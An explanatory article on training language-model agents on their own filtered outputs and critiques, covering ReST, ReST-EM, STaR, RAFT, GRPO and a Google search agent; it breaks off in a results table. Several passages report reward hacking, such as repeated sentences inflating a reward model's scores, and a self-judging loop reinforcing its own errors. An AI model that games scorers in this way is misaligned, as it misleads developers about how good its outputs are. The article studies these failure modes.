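# Language-model agents that train on their own critiques: growing-batch reinforcement learning, self-distillation and their risks

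## What does it mean for an agent to train on its own critiques?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a search engine. Some developers train these agents on the agents' own work. They record a batch of attempts, have a model criticise or score each one, and adjust the agent's model towards the attempts that did well. The adjusted model then produces the next batch. *ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind, built at Google. The agent answered questions by searching the web and learned through a version of Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), an algorithm that alternates between collecting outputs and training on the better ones.

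### Models, policies and agents

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It generates text by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it. In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from trial and reward, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next move. A language model is a policy in this sense. The notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ means the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) gives to output $a$ after context $c$.

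Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that similar outputs become more probable. The examples can be human demonstrations. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on records of people answering questions with a text-based browser. They did not expect imitation alone to take the model far beyond its demonstrators, so they also built a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. They showed people pairs of answers, asked which was better, and trained the reward model to predict the choice.

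A developer with such a score can sample many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or use reinforcement learning to shift the model's weights towards high-scoring answers. Nakano and colleagues got better results from sampling, the cruder method. People preferred the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers to the imitation-trained model's ordinary answer 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answer to that ordinary answer 58% of the time.

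Most later agents follow the pattern introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search query; the tool returns an observation; and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer. At step $t$ the context is everything so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where the $o$ are observations and the $a$ are actions. A thought is an action whose only effect is to lengthen the context. Yao and colleagues got this behaviour without training, by prompting a frozen model of 540 billion parameters with a few hand-written examples (six, for questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article).

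On those questions the method did slightly worse than the same model reasoning without a tool, getting 27.4% exactly correct against 29.4%. But Yao and colleagues read 50 failures of each method and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without a tool and none of the agent's. The agent's failures came from bad reasoning steps or, in 23% of cases, from searches that returned nothing useful.

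So an agent can go wrong in more places than a chatbot can. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally models a reply in ordinary preference training as a decision problem that ends after one move, whereas an agent makes a sequence of moves and sees only part of the state of its surroundings at each.

### One question, two searches

Aksitov and colleagues asked their agent, "What is the maximum airspeed (in km/h) of the third fastest bird?" The question comes from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions. Its compilers chose questions that a direct Google search did not answer, but for which Wikipedia contained both of the facts needed. The agent answered that the golden eagle is the third fastest bird, with a top speed of 200 mph, or 320 km/h, which matches the reference answer.

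The following illustrates how the steps in between might have gone. The model first writes that it must find out which bird is third fastest, then searches for the fastest birds and gets three snippets. It summarises them, notes that one ranks the golden eagle third, and writes that the eagle's speed is still missing. It finds the speed with a second search. The model then decides that it has enough information and drafts an answer with references to the snippets. Finally, it checks whether the draft addresses the question and whether the snippets support it. Aksitov and colleagues built both checks into the agent.

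A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, from the question to the final answer, including the thoughts, queries and snippets. The reasoning trace is the part where the model writes out its reasoning.

Suppose the first search had returned a ranking by speed in level flight, which orders the birds differently. The second search would then have been about the wrong bird. Even if the agent had carried out every later step competently and both checks had passed, the answer would still have been wrong. Someone who saw only the answer would not know which step caused the error.

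### Why training such an agent is awkward

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, in which training software measures the error in the output, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This requires every step from the weights to the error to be a smooth function. An agent that uses a search engine doesn't meet this requirement, because the query is a string of discrete words and the engine is external software, so the returned snippets have no derivative with respect to the model's weights. Aksitov and colleagues give this as the reason nobody can directly train such a system end to end.

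The obstacle is narrower than it sounds, because it blocks gradients through the tool and leaves other kinds of learning open. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ for a question $x$ is a product of the model's choices and the engine's responses:

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes the engine's terms, since they do not contain $\theta$. This leaves $\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$, which involves only text that the model wrote. Multiplying this sum by a reward for the whole attempt gives the oldest policy-gradient method, which makes the choices in good attempts more probable. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent in a similar way, treating the engine as part of the environment and masking the retrieved text so that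 the model was not pushed to imitate web pages. They report average relative gains of 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 3 billion, compared with several systems that feed search results to an untrained model.

However, their reward required an exact match with a known short answer, which suits few questions. The eagle answer fails this test because it is two sentences with references, not the string "320 km/h". Many questions people ask a search agent have no single correct answer.

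The other way around the obstacle is to copy good trajectories, since a recorded trajectory is just text, but someone has to produce them. Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each, or about 1,550 hours of browsing, and 21,548 comparisons at about 10 minutes each. Their contractors usually had a university degree, and two contractors who compared the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time. Aksitov and colleagues add that people find it hard to work out what the best sequence of steps would have been, a difficulty that money does not remove.

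Yao and colleagues had already used their large model to generate trajectories, kept 3,000 that ended in the correct answer, and fine-tuned smaller models on those. Generating trajectories has since become very cheap. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports a cost of four cents for each training trajectory kept for a web agent. That figure covers only the fees for model calls, and the tasks differ from WebGPT's, but no plausible adjustment would raise it to the cost of a quarter of an hour of a graduate's time. The main constraint now is judging which trajectories to keep.

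### Four uses of a critique

A model can supply that judgement. A self-critique is a model's assessment of its own output, whether a sentence or just a score. Developers use AI feedback when they train on judgements from any model instead of from people. Critiques serve several purposes in this literature, but only some of these uses change the model.

The simplest way for an agent to use its own critique is to revise the answer immediately. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four cycles. Across seven tasks, the final versions scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the drafts. Specific comments helped most. On a task that asked the model to reverse the sentiment of a text, the score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. In mathematics the gain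 was between zero and 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to agents that get several tries at a task. After a failed trial, a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent reads it before the next trial. On a set of 134 simulated household tasks, an agent with this memory completed 130 within 12 trials. But the signal that a trial had failed often came from outside the model. In the household tasks, it could come from a hand-written rule that caught repeated actions and overlong attempts, and in a question-answering test it came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. Neither Self-Refine nor Reflexion alters any weights, so the improvement disappears if the reflections are deleted.

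Training makes a critique's effect last, and the simplest way to train on critiques is to use them to select examples. The agent produces several candidate outputs, a judge (the model or program that scores them) ranks them, and the developers fine-tune on the winner. Aksitov and colleagues did this for individual steps, with a large language model as the judge. In the bird example, the judge might compare four possible first queries and pass one on to the training set. Its comments need not enter the training data. If all four queries are bad, however, the selected one will be bad too. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI development, reports that laboratories also use successful trajectories as training examples, although the task environments that generate them are still used mainly for reinforcement learning.

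A critique can also help the model produce a better answer than any of its first attempts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a two-turn process. The model answers a question $x_0$ with $y_0$, receives feedback $c_0$, and writes a second answer, $y_1$, based on the question, the first answer and the feedback. Training then raises the probability of answers like $y_1$ given $x_0$ alone, so that the model learns to do at the first attempt what it previously managed only after correction. In the bird example, the feedback might be that the ranking was for level flight, and the corrected trajectory would begin with a better search. The training example doesn't include the feedback, so if the feedback was wrong, the error remains in $y_1$ with no record of its source.

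Finally, a critique can inform a teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do not ask for a second attempt. They show the model the feedback $f$ and have it re-read its first attempt $y$, token by token. For each token they compute

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before that token. The ratio compares how probable the token is with and without knowledge of the feedback. A negative value means that the token looks worse in hindsight, and training makes it less likely. In one of their examples the model had written a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Most of the attempt scored near zero, with the disagreement concentrated on the few tokens at fault. A score for the whole attempt could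 not have located the mistake. The feedback in their experiments came mainly from program errors and from successful attempts at the same question, but a judge's written evaluation fits the same slot.

### Old data, new data and two kinds of distillation

All three training methods depend on which model produced the attempts. Data are on-policy if the current policy collected them, and off-policy if they come from an older version, a different model or a person. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a trajectory that was on-policy when the model produced it becomes off-policy as training changes the model. Scoring it again with a better judge updates the score, but the behaviour being scored is still that of the older model.

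Staleness matters because a model needs correction in the situations it actually gets into. If every training example begins with a good first search, the model gets no training in what to do after a bad one. Song and Zheng cite a classic result on imitation learning that, under standard assumptions, a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's own path can grow, in the worst case, to a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where further mistakes are more likely. Collecting fresh data takes more compute, since the agent must run all its searches again. ReST and similar methods compromise by collecting a new batch only once per round, where a round is one full pass of collecting, judging and fine-tuning.

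Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller, and it can learn from either the teacher's finished text or its token probabilities. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model or two versions of it, and the teacher's advantage comes from the conditions it runs under. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the same weights act as the student when given only the question and as the teacher when also given extra material, such as a verified answer. This material is called privileged information because the deployed model will not have it.

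Usage of the term "self-distillation" varies. Aksitov and colleagues apply it to training smaller models on trajectories from their large one, but that is ordinary distillation by the definitions above.

### The same model on both sides of the desk

In these arrangements, one model can write the answers, grade them and so select the data its successor trains on. Aksitov and colleagues came close to using a single model for all of this. A large PaLM 2 model generated the trajectories, and an instruction-tuned version of the same model ranked the candidate steps. The original model also graded most of the tests, after its grades had been compared with human grades.

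This can work if recognising a good output is easier than producing one, as it sometimes is. For example, finding the eagle's speed takes two well-chosen searches, but confirming that the figure appears in a snippet takes one look. In the mathematics results of Madaan and colleagues, however, a model that could not solve a problem also could not recognise that it had failed. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, it could correct some of its mistakes, and the gain rose from almost nothing to more than five points.

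A bad revision spoils one answer, but in a training loop the damage lasts longer. If the judge makes the same mistake about level flight as the agent, it approves the trajectory with the wrong bird. Fine-tuning then makes that trajectory more likely, and the next batch contains more like it for the same judge to approve.

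## How does growing-batch reinforcement learning work?

Growing-batch reinforcement learning collects one large batch of data per round and keeps it fixed while the model trains on it. It lies between online methods, which sample new outputs from the model throughout training, and offline methods, which learn from a dataset that never changes.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google developed ReST, a growing-batch method, as a substitute for online training that uses less compute. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) tests it on machine translation. The algorithm is easier to follow there than in a search agent, because translation needs no tools and takes a single step.

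### One round of ReST

ReST starts from a model already trained on human examples of the task, here a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of source sentences $x$ with human translations $y$.

In the Grow step, the model samples many translations of each source sentence, and the developers pool them with the human ones:

$$\mathcal{D}_g = \{(x_i, y_i) : x_i \sim \mathcal{D},\; y_i \sim \pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x_i)\} \cup \mathcal{D}$$

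The symbol $\theta'$ stands for the weights at the moment of sampling. A reward model then gives every pair a score $R(x, y)$.

The Improve step fine-tunes the model on the pairs that score above a threshold $\tau$. The filter is

$$F(x, y; \tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(x, y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises the filtered loss

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_g}\left[F(x, y; \tau)\, \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)\right]$$

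where $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A pair below the threshold contributes nothing. All pairs above it count equally, whether they clear it narrowly or by a wide margin.

The developers then raise the threshold and fine-tune again on the smaller, higher-scoring subset. Each Improve step starts from the weights the previous one produced and uses a lower learning rate, because language models quickly overfit small datasets. After the last threshold, the resulting policy generates the samples for the next Grow step. Sampling takes the most compute, so the method reuses each batch for several Improve steps.

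Suppose the model writes five translations of a sentence and the reward model scores them 0.60, 0.72, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.96. A threshold of 0.7 keeps four of them, 0.8 keeps three and 0.9 keeps one. The average score of the training examples rises from 0.79 for all five to 0.84, 0.88 and finally 0.96. A model that learned to imitate each subset perfectly would therefore improve at every step without any new data. But by the last step it would be learning to translate this sentence from a single example, and it would depend entirely on the reward model having scored that example correctly.

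A harder sentence might have no translation scoring above 0.7, so the first filter would remove it from training. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each source sentence, at a percentile of its own candidates' scores, so that every sentence kept some translations to train on. The results were about the same, and the gains shrank when the threshold rose above the 90th percentile.

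### Why the human translations stay in the mixture

Let $\lambda$ be the share of the batch that the model wrote. With the ordinary fine-tuning loss, training moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta'}}\big[F\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[F\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

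where $p$ is the distribution of human translations and $F$ is short for $F(x, y; \tau)$.

The term with $\lambda$ is nearly the policy gradient from the last section, with the filter's 0 or 1 in place of the reward. At the start of fine-tuning, when $\theta$ equals $\theta'$, it matches what an online method would compute. After that it no longer matches, because $\theta$ changes while the samples still come from the model with parameters $\theta'$.

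Gulcehre and colleagues include the term with $1 - \lambda$ to keep the policy from moving too far from the human translations, which they warn could lead to collapse. Its effect depends on the mixture. For one dataset, they sampled 100 candidates per sentence, so human translations would make up about 1% of the pooled set if training simply drew from it. The human translations must also pass the filter, so a rising threshold removes some of them too.

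### What ReST achieved in translation

The main comparison with online training used a German-to-English benchmark and a translation network far smaller than a modern language model. The reward model, Metric X, scored each translation using the source sentence but no human translation. On a scale of 0 to 100, the supervised model averaged 70.9. One Grow step followed by four Improve steps raised the average to 77.8. Two Grow steps, with three Improve steps after the second, raised it to 83.1.

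Training on the unfiltered first batch gave only 71.9, so nearly all of the first round's gain came from filtering. A second Grow step helped much less on an internal English-to-Chinese dataset, adding 0.8 points.

For online training, Gulcehre and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy and was then the usual algorithm for training on human preferences. PPO averaged 71.6 with 24 million distinct samples, while ReST used 16 million with one Grow step and 32 million with two. ReST with one Grow step therefore beat PPO with fewer samples, but its score of 83.1 with two Grow steps took more samples than PPO used.

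The online policy also lost nearly 8 points of BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, while ReST's BLEU score did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect reward hacking, where a model produces outputs that score well without being good. But the online policy scored only 0.7 reward points higher than the supervised model. Successful reward hacking should have raised the reward much more, so a poorly tuned baseline seems to me at least as likely an explanation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against online training in general.

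### The raters and the reward model disagreed

Gulcehre and colleagues then showed people a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST model, and asked them to score each from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant scored significantly higher than the supervised baseline. However, the human scores ranked the variants differently from the reward model scores. People rated the variant with a single Grow step highest, even though the reward kept rising with more Grow steps.

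Their explanation is that the reward model becomes less reliable as each extra Grow or Improve step moves the policy further from the kind of translations it was built to score. They had also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score, however good or bad the translation was. The scores were also erratic for translations that people rated poorly, probably because the reward model had learned mostly from good ones.

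When the developers sampled 200 translations from a ReST model and picked the highest-scoring one, the average reward of the selected translations reached the maximum possible, above that of the human translations in the dataset. Because the scorer has faults, this is poor evidence that the selected translations were better than the human ones.

The results also depended on the loss function. Plain fine-tuning on the filtered set earned the highest rewards, ahead of several more complex offline methods, but a variant with a penalty for moving away from the supervised policy did well with human raters. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model between Grow steps on fresh human ratings of the latest policy's output. They did not try this, and it would bring back some of the human labour that the loop had removed.

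### ReST-EM replaces the reward model with a correctness check

Rewards are more reliable in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) adapts ReST to such problems, with a reward $r(x, y)$ of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. This version is called ReST-EM because it derives from expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when some variables are unobserved.

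The derivation starts with a yes-or-no variable $O$, where $O = 1$ means that an output is good, and makes its probability proportional to the reward. The aim is to maximise

$$\log p(O = 1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(O = 1 \mid x, y)$$

The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives a lower bound for any distribution $q$ over outputs:

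$$\log p(O = 1 \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(O = 1 \mid x, y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The algorithm raises the bound by adjusting $q$ and $\theta$ in turn.

The expectation step holds the model at its current weights $\theta_t$ and finds the best $q$, which is

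$$q_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto r(x, y)\, \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, this is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Developers can sample from it by having the model generate answers and discarding the incorrect ones, which is the Grow step with a filter.

The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and finds the weights that bring the model closest to it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_{t+1}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

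This is ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that survived.

Neither step can lower the bound. If both steps were exact, one round would be enough for any problem the model sometimes solves, because the new model would give only correct answers to it. Later rounds help because real batches are finite, fine-tuning is approximate, and an improved model may solve problems that had no correct answer in the first batch. The guarantee covers only the problems in the training set.

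### How ReST-EM runs, and when it overfits

Singh and colleagues used PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH dataset) and 2,342 introductory programming problems (from APPS). In each round, the model generated 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set, and they added no human-written solutions. Each solution scored either 0 or 1, so raising the threshold between those values would not have changed which solutions passed.

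In each round, the latest fine-tuned model writes the solutions, but the developers then fine-tune the original pretrained model on them to limit overfitting to one task. (The paper's text states this explicitly, though its pseudocode leaves out the reset.) When Singh and colleagues compared this with ReST's practice of continuing from the last model, the two did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

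"Beyond Human Data" reports that test accuracy on MATH improved by 5.94% for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34% for the largest. On programming, it improved by 5.6% and 6.4%. The paper also compares self-written and human solutions more fairly, using one of each for about 5,000 problems. The model learned more from the self-written solutions, perhaps because they were closer to what it would have written anyway.

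Training accuracy rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, test accuracy improved most in the first round, then reached 41% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the smaller training set. Checking answers for correctness avoids the faults of a learned reward model, but it does not stop a language model from overfitting the training problems.

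Three rounds reached 41.9% on MATH, slightly above the 40.3% from a single round with three times as many solutions. The gap is small, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure the noise. In a related test, accuracy dipped slightly when they increased the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000.

### STaR, RAFT and the family resemblance

Training a language model on its own filtered reasoning predates ReST. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason its way to answers and kept the reasoning that ended in correct ones. They then fine-tuned the original model on that reasoning and repeated the process.

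A model learns nothing this way from the questions it gets wrong. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave it the correct answers to those questions as hints and asked it for reasoning that led to them. They deleted the hints before training, so each example read as if the model had found the answer unaided. This is an early use of privileged information, discussed in the last section.

STaR scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. GPT-J scored 60.0% after training to give the answer directly, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%. Without the hints, STaR scored 68.8%. On school mathematics it scored only 10.7%, up from 5.8%, and the hints made little difference.

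The filter checks only the answer, so with five choices a random guess passes a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied reasoning led the model to reach correct answers through bad reasoning more often, and that training on these solutions made the model worse. In early experiments by Singh and colleagues, hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but the wrong reasoning, so they left hints out.

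RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) came out a few months before ReST. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had a chat model write $K$ responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the response that a reward model scored highest, and repeated this until the reward stopped rising. Because RAFT ranks responses within each prompt, every prompt supplies a training example, even if its best response is bad.

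With 32 responses per prompt, RAFT raised the average reward from 0.772 to 2.294, compared with 2.077 for PPO. Human raters preferred RAFT to that PPO model on 66 of 100 prompts and preferred PPO on 14. But because of memory limits, Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights with PPO, while they updated the whole model with RAFT, so this comparison also favors RAFT.

| Method | Judge | Filter | Starting weights for each fine-tuning |
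|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | Match with the known answer | Keep reasoning that ends in the right answer; retry failures with a hint | Original pretrained model |
| RAFT (April 2023) | Reward model trained on human preferences | Keep the best of $K$ responses to each prompt | Current model |
| ReST (August 2023) | Reward model trained on human ratings | Keep everything above a threshold, then raise the threshold | Current model, after initial supervised training |
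| ReST-EM (December 2023) | Known answer or test cases | Keep correct solutions, up to ten per problem | Original pretrained model |

All four judges depend on answer keys, test cases or preference labels made by people. Aksitov and colleagues had none of these for the individual steps of their search agent, so they used a language model as the judge.

### Online training has since caught up and gone ahead

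Few developers would now choose one of these four methods as the main way to train a strong reasoning model or agent. In their 2025 survey of reinforcement learning for agents, Zhang and colleagues name four standard algorithms, none of which is filtered self-training. Three of them, including PPO, are policy-gradient methods. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

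The policy-gradient method that became the default for reasoning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of $n$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, and the algorithm gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If one answer in four is right, ReST-EM would train the model only on that answer, whereas GRPO would also make the other three less probable. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the prompt provides no training signal for GRPO.

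In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT, PPO and GRPO on mathematics and found surprisingly small differences. A 7-billion-parameter model that began at 23.6% reached 52.3% with RAFT, 52.5% with PPO and 56.3% with GRPO. RAFT reached 56.1% once they added a correction for stale samples and a limit on the size of updates.

RAFT also learned faster at first. But training only on successes quickly made the model's outputs less varied, so it explored less and GRPO overtook RAFT. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over a plainer policy gradient to ignoring prompts where every answer is wrong, rather than to dividing by the standard deviation.

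Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap on a synthetic counting task with a 4-billion-parameter model. He gave GRPO and filtered fine-tuning the same prompts and answer checker, and tuned only the filtered method. GRPO still scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher. With one set of prompts, it scored 77.8% on new problems, against 66.9% for filtered fine-tuning and 67.3% for the untrained model.

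The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they refreshed their samples at different rates. The RAFT runs of Xiong and colleagues drew new samples from the current model at every iteration, which is close to online training. Chaudhry's main comparison sampled only once, from the untrained model. With three rounds of sampling, as in ReST, accuracy rose to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO, which had refreshed its samples 300 times.

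The remaining gap cannot all be attributed to stale data, because Chaudhry's filtered method had another disadvantage. GRPO's gains came mostly on hard problems, but in one of his filtered training sets only 595 of 7,961 examples came from hard prompts. Unlike Singh and colleagues, who used a cap of ten, he did not limit how many solutions an easy problem could contribute, and he did not test whether a cap would have helped. He also tested only one task and one small model, so the size of the gap may not generalize.

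*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains agents with filtered imitation only as a baseline for online training. The paper argues that filtered imitation is likely to perform worse because it learns nothing from the samples it discards and its data become outdated as the policy improves.

The two approaches differ in degree. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a "semi-online" form of DPO in which the model that writes the answers receives the newest weights only every $s$ updates. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, while a very large $s$ gives a schedule similar to that of ReST.

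### Filtered self-training survives as a stage

Developers still use the filter-and-imitate step in 2026, mostly before or between rounds of online training. An untrained agent often produces malformed tool calls, which make early reinforcement learning unstable. *T²PO* (2026) describes a warm-up that deals with this. The base model attempts the tasks, the environment scores each attempt, and the developers fine-tune the model for one pass on the attempts that scored above a threshold.

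*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents in the physical world, puts the same step between two stages of online reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the model writes four candidate solutions to each query in a large pool, and filters for correctness and quality leave about a million examples. The developers then train the clean pretrained checkpoint on these examples, a restart like the one in ReST-EM, and begin the second stage from the resulting model. They add this step because reinforcement learning improves reasoning but is an inefficient way to spread it over many kinds of query.

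*EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, samples few attempts at tasks the agent already solves reliably and many at tasks it solves only sometimes. It then trains the agent only on the successful attempts.

The filter remains essential in this role. In an experiment from *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the language model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks before further training. Fine-tuning it without a filter on its own trajectories for 1,181 queries cut the average to 0.205, and its score for fixing bugs in real software fell from 0.608 to 0.090. Fine-tuning with the filter raised the average to 0.421. The filter mainly prevented damage here, since the gain came from one scientific programming benchmark and the average of the other four fell slightly.

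A filter also has to reject everything the developers want to remove. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on agents that can speak while the user is still talking, reports two rounds of filtered fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. One filter, meant to stop the agent from talking over the user, set a limit of 120 words. Most examples that passed were close to the limit, and training on them lowered the median only from 101 words to 97.

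## What happened when the method was applied to a search agent?

Like ReST, Aksitov and colleagues alternated between collecting data and training, but they used a prompted language model instead of a reward model and collected whole searches instead of one-step translations. After two rounds, their largest model's accuracy on the Bamboogle questions had risen by about six percentage points. A much smaller model trained on the same data nearly matched the large model's starting score. Both results come from small tests, and none of the experiments separates the effect of the AI feedback from the other changes.

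### Five kinds of model call

The agent was a fixed program that called a language model for the five jobs in the bird example: deciding whether to search again and for what, summarising the snippets, drafting the answer, checking that the draft was relevant, and checking that the snippets supported it. The model could rewrite the answer during either check. The agent could search at most ten times per question and usually received three snippets per search from an internal Google service.

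Each job has its own prompt, with five to nine hand-written examples in Python code. The question, the past actions and the number of searches left appear as variables, and the model continues the program by writing its thoughts and next action as a Python object. Ordinary software can parse this output easily, but the model has to produce valid code every time. Of the pretrained models that Aksitov and colleagues tried, only PaLM 2-L, the largest, did so consistently, so they used it to produce all the training data. The two smaller sizes, S and XS, learned from its trajectories.

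### Two ways of choosing a step

At each step the L model wrote four candidate outputs, and the program continued with the one that had the lowest perplexity. For an output $y$ of $n$ tokens in context $c$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})\right)$$

The perplexity is 1.25 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.8, and 2 if it gave every token 0.5. A low value means the wording was predictable to the model. Perplexity takes little compute because it uses only the model's own token probabilities, but it doesn't directly measure truth. A query based on a common misconception could easily have the lowest perplexity of the four.

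Aksitov and colleagues chose the training examples differently. They showed the four candidates to an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L, together with the input the agent had seen, and asked it for a short explanation and a ranking. They told the model to favour relevant, well-supported answers reached in few steps, and to rule out any output with an empty field. The top-ranked candidate became the training example.

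The ranker mostly worked on trajectories that had already run, so its choice did not change what happened next. Suppose the lowest-perplexity query for the bird question was "fastest birds". The agent runs it and gets three snippets. The ranker then picks another candidate, "third fastest bird by top speed", and that query goes into the training set without ever having been run. The training example for the following step still contains the old query and its snippets, because those are what the agent received. The ranker therefore ranks queries by how promising they look, without the results they would return.

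Before fine-tuning, Aksitov and colleagues split every finished trajectory into steps and used each step as a separate example of what to write in a given context. They did not check whether the final answer was right. Skipping this check let them keep useful steps from failed attempts, which may still contain a sensible query or an accurate summary. It also lets the agent train on open-ended questions.

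The disadvantage is that the method doesn't filter out trajectories that end in a wrong answer. The prompted L model got about 30% of Bamboogle questions wrong. If its error rate was similar on the training questions, the training set included steps from about 600 failed trajectories out of the first 2,000.

### Two rounds on the same 2,000 questions

The training questions came from four public datasets, 500 from each. One was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The other three contained questions from Reddit forums for simple explanations, history and science. Aksitov and colleagues chose to use only the questions, although they could have used HotpotQA's reference answers to filter a quarter of their trajectories for correctness, as STaR does.

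In the first round, the prompted L model attempted each question once. The 2,000 trajectories yielded 17,970 training examples, or about nine each, as expected if the agent searched two or three times per question. Aksitov and colleagues fine-tuned all three model sizes on these examples. The fine-tuned L model then attempted each of the same questions four times, which produced 8,000 trajectories and 72,424 examples. The researchers again fine-tuned all three sizes on this second batch.

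The procedure differs from ReST in several ways. Aksitov and colleagues fine-tuned only once per batch, and they used the top-ranked candidates instead of everything above a threshold, which they note is closer to RAFT. Their ranker relied only on instructions, with no training on human ratings of the task. Gulcehre and colleagues had mixed human demonstrations into the batch to keep the policy from moving too far, but Aksitov and colleagues had none apart from the examples in the prompts. They list their fixed set of questions as another difference, although ReST also drew its source sentences from a fixed dataset.

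### Scores on Bamboogle

The main results are automatic scores on Bamboogle's 125 questions. Each is the mean over ten runs, in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training data | XS | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | – | – | 70.3 ± 3.5 |
| Pilot, 500 trajectories, filtered by hand | 44.7 ± 3.1 | 56.6 ± 3.8 | 71.5 ± 2.2 |
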